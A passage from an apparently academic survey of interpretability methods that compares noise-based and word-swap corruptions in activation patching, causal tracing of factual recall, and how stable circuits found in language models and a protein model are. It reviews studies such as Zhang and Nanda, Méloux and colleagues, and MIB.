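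The linear model can't support the central claim, that the design strictly isolates each word's contribution, because $z_i$ records that a word has changed but not what it has changed to. Suppose Claude replaces only "superb". It may write "excellent" if its task is to preserve the label, or "wooden" if its task is to change it. The classifier outputs "positive" for the first text and "negative" for the second, but both have the same $z_i$. The weight for "superb" will fall somewhere between the two results, and would be different if Claude had chosen a milder adjective or received a different mix of instructions. When a text has several gaps, the fills must also make sense together, so each depends on the others.

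The method's results depend on which model fills the gaps. When GPT-4.1 replaced Claude, agreement with people fell from 0.681 to 0.578 on sentiment and from 0.626 to 0.550 on toxicity, below Integrated Gradients on both. The classifiers stayed the same, so a method that isolated each word's effect inside them should have been far less sensitive to that change.

The experiment also does not establish that fluency produced the gains, because LIME-LLM also differs from LIME in which words it masks and how it weights the edited texts. A direct test would mask the same words and use the same weights in both methods, but leave the gaps empty in one and fill them with fluent text in the other. It would also use classifiers that the researchers had trained to rely on particular words, so that they knew in advance which words mattered.

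A fluent edit can measure the difference in output between two particular texts. If a researcher replaces "superb" with "wooden" and changes nothing else, the change in the classifier's output is the effect of that swap, even if "fine" would have produced a different change. This result is easier to interpret than a general score for "superb", as long as the researcher reports both words.

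## Adding noise or swapping words to locate components

Word-importance scores rank the words of an input but don't show where in the model a word has its effect. Activation patching can show this, but its results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. They usually either add random noise to the embeddings of the key words (Gaussian noising) or swap those words for comparable ones. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tried both edits on the same models and found that the choice of edit often changed which components they identified.

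### Tracing a fact with noise

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, stores facts. They collected 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and applied a method they call causal tracing:

1. Run the prompt normally and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embedding of every token in the subject's name, here the Space Needle, and to no other token.
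3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

If "Seattle" is more probable in the third run than in the second, the restored activation carries information that the noise had removed. The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings, and the researchers sampled it ten times for each prompt.

Noise of this size has nine times the variance of the embeddings, so only about a tenth of a noised embedding's variance comes from the word. The noised embedding typically lies about $\sqrt{1+9} \approx 3.2$ times as far from the average embedding as a real word's embedding does, and it corresponds to no token in the vocabulary. Meng and colleagues also tried noise of one standard deviation, but the answer changed too little for them to trace anything.

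The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 percentage points, at layer 15. Restoring last-layer activations at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, since the model's answer is computed from them.

To find out which kind of layer was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention layers 1.6. They then restored early activations at that token while freezing the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. This removed the effect of restoring the lowest layers, but freezing the attention outputs instead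 did not.

They concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows Media Player" were exceptions, where the decisive token was the first word of the name.

### Swapping the subject instead

A word swap changes "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in", and the right answer from "Paris" to "Rome". Both prompts are ordinary English, so the model processes familiar text in both runs before any patching.

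The two names must have the same number of tokens, because patching copies an activation from one position to the same position in the other run. If one name has more tokens, every later word is at a different position in the two runs. Some edits in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) dropped words or inserted distracting ones, which changed the token count. Its patching experiments had to exclude those edits and use only replaced or misspelled words that kept the length the same.

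The swap must also produce a comparable rival answer. The logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is informative because the corrupted prompt supports "Rome" as clearly as the clean one supports "Paris". A noised prompt supports no particular rival, but Zhang and Nanda still scored the noisy runs against "Rome" to compare the two edits on the same scale.

### The same models under both edits

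For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts from the datasets of Meng and colleagues. The prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers, and they used each prompt in turn as the clean and the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts, compared with 27.0% on the original 1,000, so the pairs over-represent facts that the model predicts well.

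Restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last subject token produced a clear peak in recovery around layer 16 under noise, close to the original finding. Under swaps, that peak hardly stood out. Across the window sizes tested, the peak was two to five times higher under noise than under swaps, whether recovery was measured by probability or logit difference.

Restoring several layers together also produces a higher peak than restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects. In Zhang and Nanda's tests with noise, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed one for windows of three, five and ten layers. They suggest that a restored window may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between its layers, or that the layers may do something together that none does alone. In either case, the 6.6 points that Meng and colleagues report measure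 the effect of restoring ten layers together and are weak evidence about any one layer.

The finding about the last subject token held up better under swaps than the finding about middle layers. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle tokens of the name:

| Edit | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
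|---|---|---|
| Word swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Swaps gave the last token more weight than noise did on both measures. Under noise, the logit difference even favoured the middle tokens.

For the indirect object task, they used 500 sentences in GPT-2 small and corrupted only the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary". They then restored one attention head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The next table compares the heads detected using probability as the measure with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. Besides the name movers, that circuit contains duplicate-token and induction heads, which detect the repeated name in different ways. It also contains S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and negative name movers, which make the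 right answer less likely.

| Heads in the known circuit | Detected with swaps | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The two edits picked out different heads on every measure that Zhang and Nanda tried, and both missed most of the name movers.

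They found the missing name movers by leaving the second "John" alone and corrupting the two names in the opening clause, either with noise or by swapping in unrelated names. With logit difference as the metric, both methods detected the same five heads, which were all three name movers and both negative name movers, and no S-inhibition heads. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes which of the two names is correct, so patching traces the information that selects between them. When the opening names are corrupted instead, the names available to copy change, and patching finds the heads that do the copying. In this task, which name was corrupted mattered more than whether it was corrupted with noise or a swap.

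Results on other tasks were mixed. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swapping the numbers in addition and subtraction problems gave peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise did, the reverse of the result for facts. For multiplication, the two edits gave nearly the same results. On a task where a small model completes the documentation of a Python function, noise gave less clear results, but the same two heads stood out under both edits.

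In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small must complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. By logit difference, Zhang and Nanda detected five helpful heads with swaps and three of the same five with noise. That is more overlap than they suggest when they describe the two sets of heads as mostly disjoint. The larger problem was that noise also detected two other helpful heads and three harmful ones, which mostly did not match earlier studies of the task.

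### Whether noise breaks the model or only removes information

Zhang and Nanda suspect that the edits disagree partly because noise disrupts how the model normally works. To check, they looked at where the name movers attend at the end of the sentence. On clean prompts, these heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. A swap preserves this pattern with the two names' roles reversed. Under noise, the right name gets 0.26 and the other name gets 0.21.

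An even split of attention is weak evidence that the mechanism has broken down. The second "John" is the only clue to which name is right, so once noise hides it, even a mechanism that is working normally would have to divide its attention. A natural sentence that also leaves the answer open, such as "When John and Mary went to the office, Alice gave a book to", would be a fairer comparison than a swap, which supplies a new right answer.

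Their second test is more convincing. They restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine what the name movers do. This brought the logit difference back to 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise, where 1 is full recovery. If noise had only removed the information these heads carry, restoring it should have worked about as well as it did after the swap. Zhang and Nanda speculate that the noise also reaches the name movers by other routes.

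One head in the first layer gave an even odder result. On clean prompts, it attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition, which helps the model answer. But restoring its clean output in a noisy run made the right answer less probable. Zhang and Nanda note that this head reads the noised embeddings directly and that its usual attention pattern largely disappears under noise.

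They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory or inflated. They tested only models of up to 6 billion parameters and always copied clean activations into corrupted runs. They advise using swaps whenever possible and considering noise when no comparable word exists or the tokens cannot be aligned.

### What each edit removes

Adding noise is much easier than swapping words because it needs only one prompt rather than a matched pair. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that good pairs may be difficult or impossible to construct for some tasks, especially general behaviours, and that choosing them is subjective. Long texts are also hard to pair. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) traced how an analyst's presentation affected a model's numerical estimate, and added noise to the embeddings of the whole presentation. A swap would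 have required a second presentation that matched the first token for token.

Noise also removes information without introducing a competing answer. Swapping in "Colosseum" makes "Rome" more likely, and a restored component has to overcome that effect before "Paris" becomes the top answer. Swaps also leave in place whatever the two subjects have in common. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so a component that only registers "famous landmark" should have much the same activation in both runs, and patching will miss it. Noise removes that shared information along with everything else about the subject.

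This could explain part of the higher peak under noise for factual recall. The middle MLP layers may restore a lot of general information about the subject that noise removes but a swap leaves in place. If so, both results would be correct, but they would measure different things. Zhang and Nanda did not test this, and it doesn't explain why swaps gave the sharper peaks in arithmetic.

The main argument against noise is that the model was not trained on such embeddings, so we can't predict how its components will react to them. A component can appear important because of how it responds to the noise. The strength of the noise and the random draw can also change the result. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of models that write mathematical formulas, avoids noise for the first reason and uses token replacement and average activations instead.

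*Optimal ablation for interpretability* hides the subject without adding noise or swapping in another subject. It replaces the subject's embeddings with a constant found by training. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the particular subject. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the end of the prompt recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. Around layers 15 to 23, average recovery was higher with noise (7.0%) than with the constant (1.7%).

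The peak is higher partly because the researchers trained each constant to make the restored component recover as much as possible. Even with this training, the figures for layers 15 to 23 are near zero, which suggests that noise spreads small effects over attention layers that contribute little. These figures don't settle the dispute about MLP layers.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes how MIB, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables in language models, supplies a fixed counterpart for every input. Researchers who use MIB don't have to construct their own prompt pairs, and their results are easier to compare.

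### Models that recognise noise

More recent evidence suggests that models can recognise noise in their own activations. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Olmo, Qwen and Seed families. They showed each model two sentences, perturbed its activations on one of them, and asked which one. They used either Gaussian noise or dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero and scales up the rest. Once the perturbation was strong enough, every model reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%, compared with 50% for guessing.

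When Fornasiere and colleagues asked which sentence was about animals, for instance, accuracy stayed above 95% at strengths where the models could already locate the disturbance, so the models were not just choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question. Most models were also not just picking the less probable text, because they often gave the disturbed sentence a higher likelihood than its undisturbed version.

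In a harder version, models saw one sentence and had to say whether a perturbation had been applied. When none had been applied, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths tested, most models answered "yes" at least 95.9% of the time for noise and at least 66% for dropout, though Llama, Olmo and Gemma did less well.

In causal tracing, noise removes information, but it can also add a signal that later layers can use. Restoring an activation may then change that signal as well as bring back the fact. This is consistent with Zhang and Nanda's suspicion.

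But the experiment differs considerably from causal tracing. Fornasiere and colleagues intervened on the outputs of attention and MLP layers throughout the model, whereas Meng and colleagues added noise only to the input embeddings. Disturbing just the first third of the layers worked slightly better than disturbing all of them, so noise that enters early may be recognisable too, but Fornasiere and colleagues did not test embeddings alone. The models were also answering a direct question about the disturbance, and their ability to report it when asked does not show that it affects how they complete "The Space Needle is in downtown".

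GPT-2 XL may not have the ability at all. Fornasiere and colleagues could follow training in just one model, Olmo, whose accuracy stayed near chance for most of pretraining and rose only towards the end.

### Factual recall in newer models

Several groups have repeated the factual recall experiment on newer models, but with the same kind of noise. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran the experiment on 17 models. In GPT and LLaMA models, early MLP layers had strong effects at the last subject token, consistent with the original account. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers had the larger effect.

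When Choe and colleagues froze the attention layers at their noisy values, as Meng and colleagues had done, the effect hardly shrank in the Qwen-based models, which conflicted with their other test. They decided that freezing had failed to suppress attention properly. They then set the outputs of five layers at a time to zero and took the result as confirmation that attention matters more.

The same conflict had appeared earlier in GPT-J, where it led to the opposite conclusion. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) also reports strong effects in the earliest attention layers at the last subject token, but little difference when attention was frozen. It attributes the strong effects to attention assembling the tokens of the subject's name, and holds that attention there plays no decisive part in recalling facts about the subject. The Qwen result could likewise reflect how those models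 assemble names. Setting outputs to zero does not rule this out, because a model that cannot assemble a subject's name cannot recall facts about the subject either.

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found the original site, early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, in both LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen also showed a smaller contribution from early attention, so it may differ from the other models only in degree. The same site appeared in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, but the effects were weaker and more spread out.

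For the diffusion models, Park and Jo also checked the result without noise. They ran each model on the unedited prompt and calculated how sensitive the answer was to each MLP layer's output. The layer rankings closely matched those from causal tracing, with correlations of 0.90 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. This is better evidence for the site than another noisy run would be, because noise can't have produced the second set of rankings. Park and Jo did not report the same check for the two conventional models.

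Causal tracing became popular partly because it seemed to identify where to change a model's weights to change a fact. Meng and colleagues rewrote a single MLP layer so that GPT-2 XL would place the Space Needle in Paris, and they treated the success of such edits as evidence that tracing had found the right location. Park and Jo's results weaken that evidence. Layers with stronger tracing effects were also better to rewrite in LLaDA (correlation 0.98), but this relationship was much weaker in Dream (0.33). A successful rewrite therefore doesn't confirm that the fact was stored in that layer.

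Even an accurate location can be coarse. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP layer is divided into many parts, called experts, and only a few process any given token. They added noise to the subject and restored clean outputs at the end of the prompt. In a Qwen3 model, restoring one expert recovered about half as much as restoring its whole layer. In Mixtral, the expert they had singled out recovered less than the other active experts in its layer, and only restoring the pair together stood out. They used one draw of noise per fact and kept only facts that had single-token answers and passed thresholds on the clean and noisy results. These filters excluded more than half of the facts they examined for Mixtral.

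## How the choice among natural word swaps changes the answer

On the indirect object task, Zhang and Nanda's results depended more on which name they corrupted than on whether they used noise or a swap. A researcher who decides to use only ordinary English therefore still has most of the choice to make. Many ordinary sentences could replace the original, and each changes different facts about it.

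### What four swaps change

The original sentence is again "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and the right answer is "Mary". The sentence is still good English after each edit in the table. "Position" means whether the answer is the first or second name in the opening clause.

| Edit | Opening names, then giver | Does the answer's identity change? | Does its position change? | Does the repetition change? | What the edit can separate |
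|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the second "John" to "Mary" | John, Mary; Mary | Yes, to "John" | Yes, from second to first | A name still repeats, but it is now "Mary" | Avoiding the repeated name from always choosing the second name |
| Use three unrelated names | Alice, Bob; Carol | No single right answer remains | No single right answer remains | Yes, no name repeats | Components that need particular names or a repetition from components that need only this sentence pattern |
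| Rename both people consistently | Alice, Bob; Alice | Yes, to "Bob" | No | No, the first name still repeats | Keeping track of names from keeping track of positions |
| Reverse the names in the first clause | Mary, John; John | No | Yes, from second to first | "John" still repeats, but is now the second name | Avoiding the repeated name from always choosing the second name, and names from positions |

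Using three unrelated names both introduces new names and removes the repetition, so a component that responds may be reacting to either change. Keeping John and Mary in the opening clause and changing only the giver to Carol would better isolate the effect of the repetition.

The difference between names and positions matters most in patching. Suppose a head tells later heads which name to avoid. It could send the name itself ("avoid John") or the position ("avoid the first name"), and the model would behave identically on the original sentence. A researcher could try to find out which by copying the head's activation from an edited sentence into a run on the original. If this head alone carries the signal, the two hypotheses predict these answers:

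| Sentence that supplies the activation | If the head sends a name | If the head sends a position |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John" changed to "Mary" | John | John |
| Three unrelated names | No clear preference | No clear preference |
| Both people renamed | No clear preference | Mary |
| Opening names reversed | Mary | John |
| "John" and "Mary" exchanged throughout | John | Mary |

The most common edit, changing the second "John" to "Mary", has a large effect under both hypotheses, so it can't distinguish them, but reversing the opening names can. The model gives the same answer to the reversed sentence as to the original. If a head sends positions, the reversal changes its signal to "avoid the second name", but the second name is now John, so the change in signal and the change in name order cancel. Patching moves only the signal into the original run, where it would steer the model away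 from Mary. A researcher who looked only at the edit's total effect would see no change and might discard the most useful swap.

All of these edits miss some components, because patching has no effect where both prompts produce the same activation. Every sentence in the tables ends in "gave a book to", so a head that represents the need for a recipient plays the same role in all of them. Its activation would vary a little with the names, but the part that represents this need would not. Pooling the results of all the swaps doesn't help, because every swap misses this head. Finding it requires an edit that removes the need for a recipient, such as ending the sentence with "John read a book about".

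### Circuits that change with the data

Researchers who search for circuits automatically usually score every connection between components, average the scores over many prompt pairs and keep the connections that score highest. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and exact scoring takes two runs per connection for each prompt pair. Most researchers therefore approximate the effect by multiplying the change in activation by the output's sensitivity to it:

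$$\text{indirect effect} \approx \big(M(x_{\text{corr}}) - M(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial M}$$

Méloux and colleagues measured how stable the resulting circuits are in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were indirect object identification, the greater-than task and subject–verb agreement, in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb.

They first computed exact effects for GPT-2 small on the indirect object and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompt pairs was typically about half the mean. With the approximation, it was often larger than the mean. They conclude that a connection's effect is a random quantity that depends on the prompt pair, not a fixed property of the model.

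That is a good reason to distrust a circuit found from one pair, but it doesn't by itself make averages unreliable. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent pairs has a standard error of 5% of the mean, and the noisier approximation raises this to about 10%. The trouble probably starts at the next step, when a few dozen connections are chosen from thousands. Many of them score close to the cut-off, so an error of a few per cent can decide which ones are included.

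To see how much the circuits changed, Méloux and colleagues varied the data in three ways. They resampled the same examples with replacement 100 times, generated new examples of the same kind, and paraphrased the prompts. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 60 have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. They also measured each circuit's error, the share of inputs on which it gives a different answer from the full model.

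Their main averages are not quite comparable, because they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, and the Llama circuits for agreement had very high errors. The next table averages only the five model-task pairs for which they report all three kinds of variation.

| Change to the data | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same examples | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Generating new examples | 0.75 | 0.16 |
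| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is more stable under changes of wording than under sampling noise. That ordering is strange, because a newly generated dataset is also a random sample and should differ from the last one at least as much as a resample does. The circuits' errors also differed, with Llama-3.2-1B's at 0.66 with resampling and 0.15 with new examples on the indirect object task. The conditions probably differed in something besides how the examples were drawn, such as the amount of data, so the table is weak evidence that paraphrasing is harmless.

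They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. They give resampling figures for eight combinations of model and task. Only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement passes, with an overlap of 1.00. The other seven range from 0.33 to 0.69.

Changing the method while keeping the data fixed had even larger effects. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the greater-than task, one set of choices gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10. Their overlap was 0.086, or three shared connections, but their errors were nearly equal, at 0.19 and 0.20. For GPT-2 small on the same task, Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once and produced 330 circuits. Just 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of them, far fewer than chance would give, but only a handful appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

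Méloux and colleagues also varied the strength of the corruption in GPT-2 small, but they added Gaussian noise to the token embeddings instead of swapping words. They tested nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The set of important connections shifted as the noise grew, and the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at a strength of about 0.2. They argue that weak and strong corruptions measure different things, because different components may handle small and large departures from the original input. The size of a word swap may matter in the same way. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Arc de Triomphe changes less about the subject than replacing it with Mount Everest does, but Méloux and colleagues did not test swaps of different sizes.

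### Different connections, same computation

Circuits that share few connections may still do the same thing. The nearly equal error rates of the two greater-than circuits are only weak evidence of this, because the circuits could fail on different inputs. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether such circuits do the same thing in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, changing only the vocabulary and keeping the task and type of edit fixed.

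Makou and colleagues used a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and must produce the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the second copy of the five words with other random words, which removes the repetition. Each sequence used words from a single frequency band, out of four based on how often words occur in the model's training text. In a control condition, they drew words in proportion to frequency. In the main comparison, they used only lowercase words and matched word lengths across bands.

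They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They found the circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tests each connection in a model by replacing its activations with corrupted ones, and removes the connection if the output barely changes. They used three independent datasets per condition, which produced 75 circuits, and then ran every circuit on the words of every band.

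| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In every model, circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a circuit for rare words and one for common words would share little more than half of their connections. But two circuits from the same band differed almost as much, so most of the difference is not due to word frequency. Each circuit also worked nearly as well on other bands as on its own. Without these comparisons, a researcher who extracted one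 circuit for rare words and one for common words could easily conclude that the model copies them by different mechanisms.

Redundancy can explain why two circuits that overlap only partly may work equally well. Suppose a model can carry a word forward by either of two routes. Removing one does no harm while the other remains, but the remaining route then becomes essential, so a tiny difference in measured effects can decide which one ACDC keeps. If a task needs ten indispensable connections plus one from each of ten interchangeable pairs, two searches that choose at random from each pair will both find circuits that work perfectly. Those circuits will share about 15 of the 25 connections that appear in either one, an overlap of 0.6.

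Two other tests support the same conclusion. Models lost accuracy when Makou and colleagues kept only the connections found in all five conditions. Keeping those found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy in all four models above 70 million parameters. They also copied the model's internal state at the final position from a sequence in one band into a sequence in another. The same four models then produced the first sequence's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both sequences came from the same band. This second test is especially useful because it doesn't depend on any discovered circuit.

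One of their central results is harder to interpret. They report that adding the connections specific to one band to those common to all bands helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as it helped that band. But the gains on the band itself equal the entire gap between the common connections and the full circuit, and they say elsewhere that connections found in only one band add almost nothing. The added set therefore seems to have included connections that several bands share. If so, the 81% to 97% figure adds little to the finding that whole circuits transfer.

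The circuits also transferred less well in one direction. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. This is consistent with a single mechanism that the smaller circuits capture less completely. Still, a researcher with only the common-word circuit would have an incomplete account of how the model handles rare words.

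A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt determines whether to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of these models, disabling groups of components confirmed that the two rules depended on different parts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for circuits for the same rule, and the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect two separate mechanisms, but it is less clear whether it would detect two that share most of their parts.

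How circuits compare also depends on how strictly researchers run them. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the search did not select. When Makou and colleagues did this with the connections common to all conditions, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Such a lenient test can make an incomplete circuit look as good as a complete one.

Overlap can also make two circuits look more alike than they are. Makou and colleagues either included a connection at every position in the text or left it out entirely, so two circuits could contain the same connection but use it at different positions. They cite work by Franco and colleagues in which a head kept its general role in the indirect object task but carried different signals under different sentence templates.

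These results weaken any argument that infers different mechanisms from low overlap alone, including for the circuits of Méloux and colleagues, who say themselves that instability doesn't prove that several explanations are equally good. But the results don't show that the choice of swap is harmless, because every corrupted prompt in the copying study removed the repetition, so every search tested the same contrast with different words.

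### Changing the contrast itself

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) compares different edits on one task in ESM-3, a language model trained on proteins, with amino acids as its tokens. In the task, a stretch of a protein occurs twice, sometimes with small differences. The researchers mask one amino acid in one copy, and the model fills it in using the other copy.

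To corrupt the input, they left the copy with the gap unchanged and altered the other copy in one of four ways. They replaced every amino acid with the one that most often replaces it in evolution, replaced half of them with their least likely substitutes, shuffled the segment, or masked all of it. The likely substitutes are closest to a natural edit because they resemble the mutations that real repeats accumulate.

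For each edit, Pomerants and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept 85% of the model's performance. The circuits shared a core, and likely substitutes gave the smallest or nearly the smallest circuit for every type of repeat. Most of each small circuit was also part of the larger circuits that the other edits produced. The researchers conclude that the choice of edit affects the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it captures.

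The circuits could also be small because patching missed components that respond only to chemical type. A likely substitute is chemically similar to the original, so these components would have nearly the same activation on both inputs. Pomerants and colleagues have evidence against this explanation. They tested each circuit with the other edits by replacing the activations of everything outside it with those from a differently corrupted protein. The small circuits performed about as well as the larger ones, which they should not have done if the search had missed something important. With a threshold of 85%, the search could still have missed less important components. The individual neurons within the circuits depended somewhat more on the edit. Shuffling recovered 83% of the neurons found with likely substitutes, but only 73.5% of those that the researchers had linked to biological properties.

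The agreement among the four edits is reassuring, but all of them remove the same thing, the match between the two copies. A contrast that changes more than the behaviour of interest can fail altogether, as Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, found with Gemma-2-2B. Their aim was to reduce unwanted behaviour by adding vectors to the model's activations, which is an intervention, but they chose those vectors by comparing two sets of prompts. They broke the activations down into features, meaning patterns that each stand for roughly one concept, and looked for pairs of features in successive layers that were active together. Each pair received the score

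$$S = P(\text{pair active} \mid \text{target prompts}) - P(\text{pair active} \mid \text{contrast prompts})$$

and they kept the pairs with the highest scores. Anything equally common in both sets cancels out, as in patching. Anything found only in the target prompts survives, even if it has nothing to do with the behaviour.

Saadatinia and colleagues kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the contrast set. The table gives the resulting reduction in each behaviour.

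| Contrast set | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.167 | 0.070 |
| New prompts from the same domain | 0.191 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| General web text | 0.118 | 0.000 |

For toxicity, unrelated text worked. The target prompts were also web passages, so toxicity was probably the main difference left after subtraction. With general web text, the selected connections again changed much more than their effect. Only 7% matched the original ones, but the vectors still pointed in a broadly similar direction and still reduced toxicity.

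The sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions in which a user first states an opinion. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that text without this format can't isolate sycophancy. Features for answer options and question layout are common in the target prompts but rare in Wikipedia articles, so they score highly and can crowd out the features related to sycophancy.

That can't be the whole explanation, because new prompts from the same domain had already cut the effect from 0.070 to 0.014, below the 0.02 threshold the researchers use elsewhere for counting an effect. But when they redrew both the target and the contrast prompts at random from fixed pools, the effect averaged 0.073 over two draws. The sycophancy effect seems to depend on a closely matched contrast, and prompts that share a format don't always match closely enough.

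### Fixing the pair, or using several

One practical response is to fix the pairs in advance. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB* that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, for example, the experiment measures how the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it produces the right name at all. In their benchmark, an indirect object sentence has eight fixed counterparts, made by replacing the giver with a third person, renaming both people, swapping the two names in one or both places, and combining these changes.

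The benchmark uses different counterparts for different purposes. To score methods that find circuits, Mueller and colleagues replace only the giver, so that no name repeats and the sentence has no right answer. To score methods that find what a component represents, they use three exchanges. The first reverses the opening names, the second changes the giver to the other person, and the third does both. In the patching example above, the first and third exchanges separate names from positions, but the second does not.

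Their multiple-choice questions allow a similar separation. Suppose the right answer is option D, "pink". Moving "pink" up to third place changes both the position and the letter of the answer, which becomes C. Relabelling the options E, Z, F and L without reordering them changes only the letter, which becomes L.

Relabelling also shows that an edit can look natural to a reader and still be hard for a model. Qwen-2.5 0.5B answered all of the original questions correctly but only 52% of those with random letters. Patching from prompts that the model gets wrong about half the time mixes the effect of the new letters with the effect of the model's failure at the task, so researchers need to check accuracy on the edited prompts as well as the originals.

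Fixed pairs let researchers compare methods fairly, because nobody can improve a score by choosing a more convenient swap, and a difference between two circuits can't come from a difference between their prompts. But the scores then apply only to the contrast that the benchmark's designers chose. In the pair that Mueller and colleagues use for circuits, both sentences offer the same two names to copy. A method that finds the components that detect a repeated name, but often misses those that respond to which names are available, could still score well on this pair. If every laboratory uses the same pair, they will also all miss whatever its two prompts share, and their agreement may be mistaken for independent confirmation.

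Researchers who use several swaps should keep those that change the right answer apart from those that preserve it, because the two kinds need different scores. When a swap preserves the answer, the clean and corrupted runs have nearly the same logit difference, so the usual recovery scale from 0 to 1 is meaningless and researchers have to report the effect as a plain change in the logit difference. Averaging the two kinds would also hide the most informative pattern, which is that different heads respond to different swaps. In the patching example, a head that sends positions reverses the answer when its activation comes from the sentence with reversed opening names, but has no effect when it comes from the sentence with "John" and "Mary" exchanged throughout. A head that sends names does the opposite, so the two heads would look the same if their effects were averaged over both swaps.

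Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how a circuit changes as the corruption varies, and Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches per condition and keeping the connections that most of them find. This can take a lot of computing time. The 75 circuits for the copying task took about 736 GPU hours. A faster check is to search with one swap and then test the resulting circuit with the others, as Pomerants and colleagues did with their corrupted proteins. If the circuit fails under a swap that the full model handles well, the search with the first swap missed something, and the researcher knows which contrast to use for the next search.

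## Using deliberately unnatural text to separate explanations

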